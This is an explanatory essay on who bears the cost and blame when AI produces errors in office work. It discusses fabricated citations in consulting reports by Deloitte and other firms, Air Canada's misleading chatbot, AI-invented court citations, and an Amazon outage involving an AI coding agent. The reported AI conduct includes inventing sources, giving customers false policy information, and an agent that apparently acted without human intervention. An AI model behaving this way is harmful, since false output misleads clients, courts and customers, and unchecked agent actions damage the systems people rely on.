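In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, a global accounting and consulting firm, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. It delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025, for a fee of about A$440,000.

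In a letter to the finance department, which the government later released under its freedom of information law, Deloitte (2025) described how it had used AI. The employment department had agreed to one use, a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources and a style guide. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

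The second chore involves more than retyping, because a model completing a partial citation will fill in whatever is missing, and it can produce a plausible but false title as easily as a real one.

The client also looked at the footnotes. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine with broken links and three with page numbers. Checking links can't expose an invented book, because a citation to a book usually has no link.

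Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors in August. He saw a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. The book, which he had never heard of and which seemed to be outside her field, did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the press, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

In the most serious error, Deloitte quoted words that a federal judge never wrote, and misspelled the judge's name. It cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders in a leading welfare case, but the orders have no such paragraphs. Rudge thought this worse than the invented books because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

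Deloitte's explanations varied with the audience. In its letter of 2 September, it told the finance department that AI tools had caused the citation errors. A month later, it didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated them. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, cite an unnamed source who said that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about AI. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent on 14 October, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia took responsibility for a failure to follow the firm's review processes. These accounts are compatible, since a person can fail to check a source that AI invented.

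The corrected version, dated 26 September, dropped a dozen references to two nonexistent works by Crawford, along with the judge's quotation. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Finance officials told a Senate hearing that this came to A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The department still paid about 78% of the price, and its staff spent time checking the references one by one. The two sides settled the matter between themselves, so no court decided how much Deloitte owed for the invented citations.

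Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The department agreed, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis.

Deloitte is right on one point, that errors in the footnotes don't show the code analysis was wrong. The AI disclosure that Tadros and Karp quote concerns the approved code-analysis tool, whereas Deloitte, in its letter, blames later work on the case summary and citations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, had separately found unlawful decisions in the same welfare system.

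But if the findings were still sound without those sources, they never depended on them. Rudge called the sources "tokens of legitimacy". A reader who can't repeat an analysis of a government computer system has to judge it partly by signs of care such as footnotes, and in this case those signs were false.

Checking the citations would have been cheap. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, counted 141 citations in the report and judged 19 of them invented. At ten minutes each, looking them all up would take 23.5 hours and cost about A$3,500 at an assumed A$150 an hour. The refund alone was 28 times as much. On these figures, a firm in Deloitte's position would save money on average by checking if there is more than about a 1-in-28 chance that its report contains invented sources and that somebody outside will notice.

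Deloitte may also lose more in future government work than it refunded. The employment department had given the firm contracts worth almost A$25 million since 2021. In December 2025 the finance department was reviewing whether to keep Deloitte on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

### Similar errors at other consulting firms

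Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a 526-page health care staffing plan, for which Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported in November 2025 that the plan cited research papers that don't exist. Some of the false citations named real researchers who had never worked together.

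Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations but not to write the report, and it stood by its recommendations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). In 2026 the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to paNOW. The provincial accountants' body was investigating the firm, and suppliers now have to declare any intended use of AI before they can win a contract (The Independent, *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*).

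The other cases involve reports that firms published to promote their expertise. GPTZero examined KPMG's October 2025 report on AI agents and found that only five of its 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. Organizations named in the report, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, called KPMG's claims about them untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing what had happened. EY, another of the four largest accounting firms, had withdrawn a study of loyalty programs the month before.

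In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero accuses PwC Middle East of claiming that four governments, including Denmark's, used a PwC product for which GPTZero found little evidence. A web address in another PwC report contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. The Financial Times verified errors in the reports, according to Constantin's *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026). PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports*, and did not publicly attribute the errors to AI.

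The evidence against Accenture is weaker. GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers, but its count can include real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author. Accenture researchers wrote two of the papers, which were not official company publications. Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in the third, on agriculture, and said it had found no evidence of AI hallucinations, though it declined to explain how it knew. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) warns, despite its headline, against reading the figure as 31 proven fakes.

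| Work | Who found the errors | What the firm accepted about AI | Known cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, government review | University researcher | AI tools caused the citation errors | A$97,587 refund, corrections, apology |
| Deloitte Canada, health staffing plan | News outlet | It used AI for a small number of citations | Corrections, professional investigation |
| KPMG, report on AI agents | GPTZero | No public admission | Withdrew the report |
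| PwC Middle East, four reports | GPTZero | No public admission | Corrections |
| Accenture, agriculture paper | GPTZero | Denied finding evidence of AI errors | Corrections |

GPTZero sells the tool that found most of these errors, so it gains from publicity about them. Its method is also imperfect, because human authors made bad citations long before chatbots existed. The stronger evidence comes from organizations that disputed what was written about them.

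The firms that published promotional reports had no paying client to refund. Anyone who relied on a false figure in them would usually have no contract to sue under, and would struggle to show that the firm owed them a duty of care. Trade publications had already repeated KPMG's claims, and chatbots were citing them. When readers can't recover their losses, a firm has less financial reason to check its figures than the possible harm would justify.

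### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer who relies on a company's direct answer has a better claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot indicated that Moffatt could book a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada later refused the discount because it didn't allow applications after booking.

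Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation against the airline in British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). To win such a claim under Canadian law, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

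Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* explains. The tribunal rejected this. If it had agreed, any company could have avoided paying for false statements by having software make them, since a chatbot has no money to compensate anyone.

The airline's other defense was more reasonable. It admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but pointed out that the same message linked to the correct policy, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The tribunal found that a customer can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another, Business Law Today notes. A disclaimer or link is therefore weak protection when the chatbot's answer looks complete.

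Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Software can repeat the same mistake far more often than one employee can. If a thousand customers had relied on the same answer and claimed the same amount, the damages would have exceeded C$650,000.

The decision doesn't bind courts, even in British Columbia. A business customer might also do worse, because its contract may say that it can't rely on informal messages. But the decision's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Moffatt used the chatbot the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of program. An airline that lets a modern AI agent write its own answers has more ways to mislead a customer.

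### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts can penalize the person as well as the firm. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Citing an invented case violates that certification, whether a person or an AI invented it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported example involving AI-invented cases, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023.

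Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The number of cases listed roughly tripled in under ten months, from about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

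The count includes people who represented themselves, so it isn't the number of lawyers punished. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now write with AI, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate either. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely.

The penalties are usually modest. A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The judge spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 toward the other side's costs, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge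 Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. The plaintiffs lost their lawyer as a result, so such errors can harm clients too.

Large firms make these mistakes too. Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite US law firm, apologized to a judge in April 2026 for a filing with several hallucinations. A High Court judge in England criticized Pinsent Masons after one of its lawyers submitted AI-generated letters with false legal information.

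Invented citations are probably found more often in court than in consulting because opposing lawyers read every citation and gain from finding a fake. Nobody had that incentive with Deloitte's report, and the errors surfaced because one reader happened to know the supposed author. A firm that plans to reduce its checking should consider how likely outsiders are to find its errors, because that determines how much of the loss it bears, though errors that nobody traces still hurt the client.

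### What the AI vendor promises

A firm that has paid a client or customer for an AI error might try to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI. It could recover little under the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2025. Neither company promised accurate output, and both made their business customers responsible for evaluating it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic also required those customers to warn their own users to check factual claims independently.

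Both companies excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. With some exceptions, they also limited their liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the manufacturer pays the vendor only $10 a month for its cost deck, it could recover at most $120, even if a wrong total in a loan application costs it $50,000. A company that pays $1 million a year has a much higher limit, but it would still have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and the vendor never promised a correct total.

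Both vendors did agree to defend business customers, subject to conditions, against claims that AI output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for its paid Copilot products. This protection helps if a slide copies a photographer's picture, but not if a number on the slide is wrong.

The difference makes commercial sense because the vendor chose the training data and can judge the copyright risk better than its customers can. It doesn't know whether a customer will use a particular spreadsheet for a minor decision or to decide whether to close a factory. In the last section's example, missed errors cost an average of $200 per task. A vendor that charged 76 cents for the task would have to charge more than 250 times as much to cover them.

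A cheap AI deliverable isn't a full substitute for a consulting firm's, partly because the client has less recourse if it is wrong. A client who hires Deloitte can ask for a refund, complain to a professional body or sue, although Australian professional standards law limits Deloitte's liability. If a chatbot produced the same report, the client would have only the vendor's terms to rely on. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and companies that sell finished work made by AI could accept more liability to win business, but they would have to charge for it.

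### What insurers exclude and offer

Professional liability insurance pays when a client sues a firm over negligent work. Many older policies don't mention AI, so an insurer would probably treat a claim over an AI-written report much like a claim over a person's. But this insurance usually doesn't cover refunded fees or court fines, so firms normally pay costs like Deloitte's refund and the lawyers' sanctions themselves.

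Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that would remove claims arising from almost any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The Verisk exclusions matter less for office work, because general liability mainly covers injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation, and was already unlikely to cover a mistake like a wrong figure in a client's forecast.

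Insurers have a particular reason to worry about AI, because the same error could affect many customers at once. Analysts at different firms rarely make the same mistake in the same week, so an insurer can spread the cost of their errors across its customers. But if a popular model starts to misread a common tax form, thousands of policyholders could file claims together.

Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Toronto company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected and the customer faces a claim. For example, a policy could pay if a chatbot that usually answered 95% of questions correctly dropped to 85%.

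Under a policy of that kind, the firm still pays for the ordinary 5% of errors. An insurer can sensibly cover an unexpected decline in accuracy, but a steady error rate is a predictable cost. A firm that insured against it would pay the expected loss in premiums, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurance can protect a firm from a rare disaster, but it doesn't lower the average cost of careless work.

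### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to include software and AI systems. EU countries must apply the new directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person needs to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

These rules don't cover the usual losses from bad office work. Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. The rules exclude property used only for professional purposes, and any data used professionally, even if it is also used privately. Lawmakers also stated that purely economic loss doesn't by itself create liability under the directive. Someone who loses family photos because of a defective AI assistant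 may therefore have a claim under the directive, but a manufacturer that loses a loan because of a wrong total doesn't.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in some claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country's contract and negligence law therefore still governs financial losses. Under its contract with the vendor, the manufacturer can usually recover no more than one year's fees, unless a national court refuses to enforce that limit.

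## How firms decide which employee is responsible

A firm that can't pass the cost of an AI error to its vendor or insurer still has to decide which employee answers for it. Answering for an error means explaining what went wrong, fixing it and sometimes accepting discipline, such as a warning or a lost bonus. An AI agent can help with the explanation and the repair, but the firm can't discipline it. Any firm that hands work to AI therefore needs a person to be responsible for that work, and firms choose that person in different ways.

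### The arrangements firms use

The simplest rule makes whoever used the tool responsible for what it produced. Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that apologized to a judge in April for AI-invented material, has such a rule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the apology, in which the partner Andy Dietderich quotes the rule in the firm's manual that lawyers "must independently check all answers, case citations, and other information" from an AI program. The quoted passages don't specify how much time a lawyer should spend checking, or whether a second AI tool counts as an independent check.

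Many firms add sign-off by someone more senior. At a large law firm, according to Above the Law (2026), a junior lawyer prints out the cases and checks each citation, then a mid-level lawyer does the same. Sullivan & Cromwell also had a citation review, but it missed both the AI's fabrications and some errors that people had apparently made. Dietderich signed the letter alone and took responsibility. The legal journalist David Lat assumed that an associate had made the mistake, since nobody pays a senior partner $2,500 an hour to do legal research. If so, Dietderich answered to the court for an error that an associate made and others failed to catch.

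Amazon introduced a similar rule for software in March 2026, after a series of outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for changes they make with AI. The rule depends on engineers disclosing their use of AI and on everyone agreeing how much AI help requires a sign-off.

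Governments and some companies appoint an owner for each use of AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which writes the AI rules for federal agencies, tightened them in December 2025 to "ensure designated accountability for AI use cases" (*Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, 2025). Each use the policy covers needs a named owner, but the agency's *Standard for accountability* allows accountability to "be split between roles, for example, between business and technology areas". For its own AI uses, the agency makes the owner of the computer system and the executive sponsor of the AI use jointly responsible, and it keeps a register of all uses.

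Splitting the role between a business owner and a technology owner makes sense because few people understand both a department's work and the software behind it. But it lets each owner assume the other has checked the agent's work. If an agent takes a figure from the wrong file, the technology owner can say the software worked, and the business owner can say they never chose the file.

A central team may also decide which tools staff can use and for what. In Canadian HR Reporter's *It was the AI, not me* (2026), employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe recommends that employers list the approved tools, the information staff may enter and the human review they must do. Sullivan & Cromwell gives lawyers access to the tools only after they complete two training modules. Approving a tool settles little about any particular file, and staff may use it for something nobody approved. Deloitte's Australian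 team, for example, went beyond the one use of AI that its client had agreed to.

### One wrong figure in a board deck

Suppose an agent makes eight slides for the manufacturer's board and takes the freight costs from an outdated copy of the ledger. The slides show freight 2% over budget when the true figure is 9%, and the board renews the carrier's contract. Somebody notices the error a month later. The times in the table are illustrative.

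| Arrangement | Who has to explain the figure | What record there is | What that person could have checked before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers for the output | The analyst who ran the agent | The analyst's instructions, and a list of the files the agent opened if the firm keeps one | In twenty minutes, the totals against the ledger |
| A manager signs off | The finance director | A dated approval | In ten minutes, whether the figures look plausible and agree with each other |
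| A named owner answers for the agent | The head of finance systems | A register entry, test results and logs of earlier runs | Nothing in this deck, only how the agent did on earlier ones |
| A central team approves tools | The chair of the AI committee | A form that allows the agent to prepare internal reports | Nothing in this deck, only whether to allow this kind of use |

The analyst had the best chance of catching the mistake, but only if they knew a newer ledger existed. Checking the slides against the same outdated copy would have shown that everything matched. The finance director had less chance, because a 2% overrun is ordinary and the eight slides agreed with each other. The approval shows that the director accepted the deck, but not which figures the director looked at, so a month later it does little to establish who was responsible.

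The head of finance systems never saw the deck but is most likely to find the cause of the error. They might find in the logs that the agent opens the first ledger it finds whenever several have similar names, and a small change to its instructions could prevent the same error in April. The committee can stop other departments from using the agent until then. A firm that names an owner for the agent and removes the analyst would therefore improve its later decks, but it would have had nobody to catch the error in this one.

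### Who takes the blame

In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, 43% of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter. Among the HR heads, 41% believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI output. An employee in both positions would be blamed for errors they didn't feel safe correcting.

These answers reflect how people feel, and Lapointe cautions against treating "being blamed" as the same as unfair discipline. IBM also found that 76% of employees felt safe questioning AI where the head of HR shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stay with people, compared with 43% where HR only advised. Firms that involve HR may be better at listening to staff in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that sharing this responsibility makes employees feel safer.

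Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK in August 2025, according to HR Dive. When asked who is responsible for an AI agent's mistake, 22% chose the person using it, 20% the IT team and 9% whoever built it. A third said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know. Only 19% of organizations in the survey measured their agents' errors, so most would have trouble showing whether a mistake was isolated or recurring.

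The way a firm describes its AI may also change who feels responsible. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance, 23% of whom said their organization lists AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. The researchers then gave managers twenty minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, and some that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

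In a preliminary paper covered by Fortune (2026), managers whose firms already put AI agents on their organization charts were 16% less accurate at flagging errors when documents were labeled as the work of an AI employee rather than an AI tool. These managers also took about nine percentage points less of the responsibility themselves and gave eight more to the AI. They asked for another person's review 72% of the time instead of 50%, although an unnecessary request cost them money. Fortune reported the drop in accuracy for managers generally, but the labels made no significant difference across all 813 managers in the analysis.

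If the subgroup was 23% of the sample, it had fewer than 200 people split across three groups, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Their direction fits an account in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*, in which one participant in the research described colleagues who routinely blamed an AI system called Kevin for errors. Blaming Kevin is harmless as a joke, but the firm can't discipline Kevin, and an extra budget review takes up another person's time.

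### When discipline is fair

Lapointe applies the same test for discipline that employers use for any other work tool. An employee who damages the company can fairly face discipline if they knew the rules and still used an unapproved program or sent its output to a client without reading it. Someone who followed the policy, used judgment and double-checked but still missed something is in a different position. Lapointe advises employers to investigate and hear the employee's account before deciding, and not to set automatic penalties for particular kinds of mistakes.

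A rule to check everything makes this test hard to apply. If a lawyer must verify every item that the AI produces, any error that gets through is evidence that the lawyer broke the rule, however careful they were. Such a rule protects the firm more than it guides staff, because the firm can show that it told them what to do. A rule requiring the analyst to trace the five largest totals to the current ledger would be easier to follow, and an investigator could check whether the analyst had followed it.

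Firms seldom publish their internal discipline, so public cases are few and probably unrepresentative. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal course about using AI, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). The partner had uploaded the training materials to an AI platform and had to retake the test. A firm can prove that kind of rule-breaking from the upload alone. To discipline the analyst over the freight figure, however, the manufacturer would have to show that a careful person with twenty minutes would have found the error.

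### Staff who hide their use of AI

All these arrangements assume that the firm knows when an employee has used AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers between December 2024 and January 2025 for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026). The interviewees saw removing traces of AI from their work as a sign of professional expertise, whereas earlier research had mostly attributed hiding AI use to shame or a wish for status.

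Nineteen interviews can't show how common it is for employees to hide their use of AI. A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, cited by Xia and colleagues, suggests that about half of employees were less than open with their employers about using it. Many firms have since bought AI licenses and written policies, so the share may have fallen. But employees still have a reason to hide their use, because colleagues and clients tend to think less of work when they learn that AI helped.

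Hiding the use of an AI agent harms a firm's ability to assign responsibility more than it harms the work. A finance director who believes an analyst built a deck by hand will check the things that analyst usually gets wrong, such as late corrections, but not whether the figures came from the right ledger. The analyst can't attach a list of the files the agent opened without revealing that they used an agent. If the analyst used a personal account, the firm has no record at all, and the owner of its approved agent can't learn from any error because that agent didn't make it.

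Strict penalties for AI errors can make employees more likely to hide that they used AI. An analyst who expects to be punished for these errors but not for ordinary slips has a reason to report an AI's mistake as a typing error. A firm that wants accurate records of errors has to treat admitting AI use as routine.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can be unfairly blamed for its failure, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, that person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

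One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had put up with a recurring filter problem for weeks. Newspapers mostly blamed human error.

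In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

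Office software vendors similarly tell business customers to evaluate the output, and the customer's own policy passes that duty to the employee. If an agent then produces a wrong freight total, the vendor has kept its promises, and only the analyst who had twenty minutes to check the total has broken a rule.

The comparison has limits. Elish chose cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often the pattern occurs, and they deal more with public blame than legal liability. The operators and pilots also made serious mistakes. Unlike a pilot in a stalling aircraft, an analyst can refuse to send the deck, but that helps only if the analyst can do it an hour before a board meeting without suffering for it.

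Elish also describes a case in which the technicians operating a machine were not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Nearly two years passed before the accidents became public, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the software. This evidence protected the technicians because it was gathered before anyone settled on a culprit. A log of the agent's steps could protect the analyst in the same way.

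A dispute over an Amazon outage shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a firm is blaming people for an automated system's failure that they had little control over. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud tool that shows customers their costs went down in one region after engineers used the company's AI coding agent, Kiro. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

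Both accounts may be accurate. Amazon is right that loose permissions are dangerous with any tool, but permissions that are acceptable for an engineer who hesitates before a drastic step may be too loose for an agent that acts within seconds. Whether "user error" was a fair description depends on who gave the agent that access and whether managers had encouraged engineers to let it work alone. Neither is clear from the public accounts.

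### Whether managers already do this

One reply to Elish is that managers have always been responsible for work they didn't do. A finance director signs the accounts without adding up the invoices, and few people call that unfair. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues partly supports this. Managers who believed a human employee had drafted the documents took about 56% of the responsibility themselves, almost the same as the 59% among those who believed they had used an AI tool.

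Managers don't spend long on each piece of work either. Suppose a manager supervises six analysts who each hand in three files a week. If the manager spends 1.4 hours a week reviewing them, the average for consultants in the survey used for the analyst's week, each file gets less than five minutes. A person who approved the work of ten agents, each producing ten files a day, would have about four minutes per file in a seven-hour day. The time per file is similar, but the second job would leave no time for anything else.

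The manager's five-minute check of the analysts' files is the last of several. Each analyst has spent hours with the figures, worries about looking careless, and may warn the manager that the freight number is shaky. The manager also hired some of the analysts and knows which one rushes on Fridays. The person approving the agents' files may be the first to look at them, and if the agents share a model, they may all make the same mistake.

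People do take responsibility for output on this scale. A head of payroll answers for ten thousand payslips a month without reading them, by testing the system, checking a sample and investigating complaints. Suppose two of the agents' hundred daily files contain a serious error and the approver checks twenty files at random. The chance of finding at least one of the two is:

1 − (80 ÷ 100) × (79 ÷ 99) ≈ 36%

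Over five such days, the approver has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error, so they would soon learn that the agents have a problem. But any particular wrong file has only a 20% chance of being in the sample. Sampling therefore suits routine reports that colleagues can correct later, but it is a poor safeguard for a deck that goes to the board tomorrow.

The reply to Elish therefore holds if the firm changes what the person answers for. Someone can fairly answer for how well a group of agents works if they can test the agents, limit what the agents do and switch them off. But if the firm still requires a signature on every file and allows only four minutes for each, the reply fails, because the signer guarantees something they had no means of knowing. Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible, and setting review standards that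 stop managers from passing files to a colleague instead of checking them.

### Which roles depend on a signature

A role that exists mainly to sign for work is hard to give to AI, even when AI could do every calculation behind the signature. The board wants someone it can question about the freight costs and, if necessary, replace. Courts require a lawyer's signature on a filing, however good the software becomes. Amazon responded to its outages by having senior engineers approve more changes, which made their role more necessary.

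Such a role can still cover more work. If one finance director can answer for the agents of three plants, the firm needs one person in the role instead of three. How far a firm can combine roles this way depends on how much output one person can honestly answer for. The arithmetic above suggests that one person can answer for many routine files but very few important ones.

A role that only supplies files to the person who signs is easier to remove, because nobody outside the department asks its holder to explain anything. But these roles often include checking that isn't in the job description. At a law firm, the junior lawyer who drafts a filing also checks the cited cases when printing them out. If the firm gives the drafting to AI and cuts the junior's job, that checking passes to the next person up, who costs more.

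The same happens with the monthly cost deck. If the finance director took over the analyst's twenty-minute check, at an assumed $150 an hour, the check would cost $50 instead of $20. The firm's saving per deck, before counting the cost of missed errors, would fall from $90 to $60. The director also wouldn't know that a newer ledger existed, and somebody would still have to redo the one deck in five that fails.

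The analyst doesn't have to sign the slide deck, but when a board member questions the freight figure, the finance director phones the analyst, who knows which ledger is current and why the plant disputes the credit. This makes the analyst responsible in practice, and harder to replace than a colleague who only puts the director's figures into the firm's template.

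## Replacing people because AI is better, cheaper or harder to blame

Firms don't always replace people for the reasons they give in public, and different reasons leave different evidence. If the manufacturer hands its analyst's work to an agent, the managers may believe that the agent does the work better, or well enough at a much lower price. They may also like that nobody in particular will have to answer for the result.

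| Reason | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is better | The firm tested AI on its own past work, and would keep it even at the analyst's price | Nobody compared the results |
| The work costs less | Total cost fell, including checking, repairs and other people's time | One budget shows the savings and another the extra work |
| Blame is harder to assign | The firm uses AI mostly for unpopular decisions, keeps no logs and allows no appeals | A named person can explain and reverse each decision |

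The evidence that AI can do better work is strongest for tasks that produce a single file. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts preferred GPT-5.2's work outright to that of professionals in half of the comparisons. But software that does one task well can make the work around it worse. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) studied people writing image captions. Grading all the captions with AI cost $11.67 plus a day of programming. For the same number of captions, people assigned to an AI judge did worse work than those assigned to a human judge, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much quality normally varies). A manager who compared the judges only on price and accuracy would have missed this drop in quality.

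### So-so technologies

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for technologies that displace workers without making production much cheaper or better. Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* gives self-checkout machines and automated phone lines as examples.

Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the loss of work that machines take over. The productivity effect is the extra demand for other work when production gets cheaper and the business grows. A firm will switch to a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person, so workers can suffer the whole displacement effect with almost no productivity effect.

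The monthly cost deck costs $150 when the analyst makes it. If an agent's deck cost $140, including checking and repairs, the analyst would lose about two hours of paid work and the firm would save $10. If it cost $15, the analyst would lose slightly more work, but the firm would save $135, which it could spend on other things, possibly including other people's work.

Under the cost formula for checked AI work, GPT-5 was close to a so-so technology in 2025, because it saved only 15% of the cost of the average GDPval task after review and rework. At a win rate of 0.8, the same formula gives a saving of 56%. A higher win rate can therefore turn an agent from a poor replacement into a good one within a year.

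Acemoglu gives four reasons why firms buy so-so technology anyway. The firm may still gain slightly, and it doesn't count what displaced workers lose. Managers may believe the hype, or accept poor results now to gather data and experience for later. Firms can also shift part of the cost to their customers.

Suppose a phone bot saves an airline $5 per call but takes the caller an extra half hour, worth $10 at $20 an hour. The airline and the caller together are $5 worse off, but the airline's accounts show only the saving. Companies gain most from this when customers can't easily leave, and Acemoglu points out that US airlines face little competition.

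Costs can move between departments in the same way. If the analyst's department sends out agent-made decks without the twenty-minute check, it saves $20 per deck. If six managers then each spend ten minutes working out which freight figure is right, that costs the firm $100, assuming their time costs $100 an hour. The firm loses $80 overall, but the head of the analyst's department can report a saving.

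### Workslop

In September 2025 BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab named this second kind of cost "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports their online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. Each incident took almost two hours to deal with.

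BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a firm of 10,000 people, that gives:

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million a year

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports a sample of 1,004 and describes the $186 as a cost per employee. Applied to every employee, that would total $22 million, so BetterUp's headline figure of $9 million fits only if the $186 applies to some employees.

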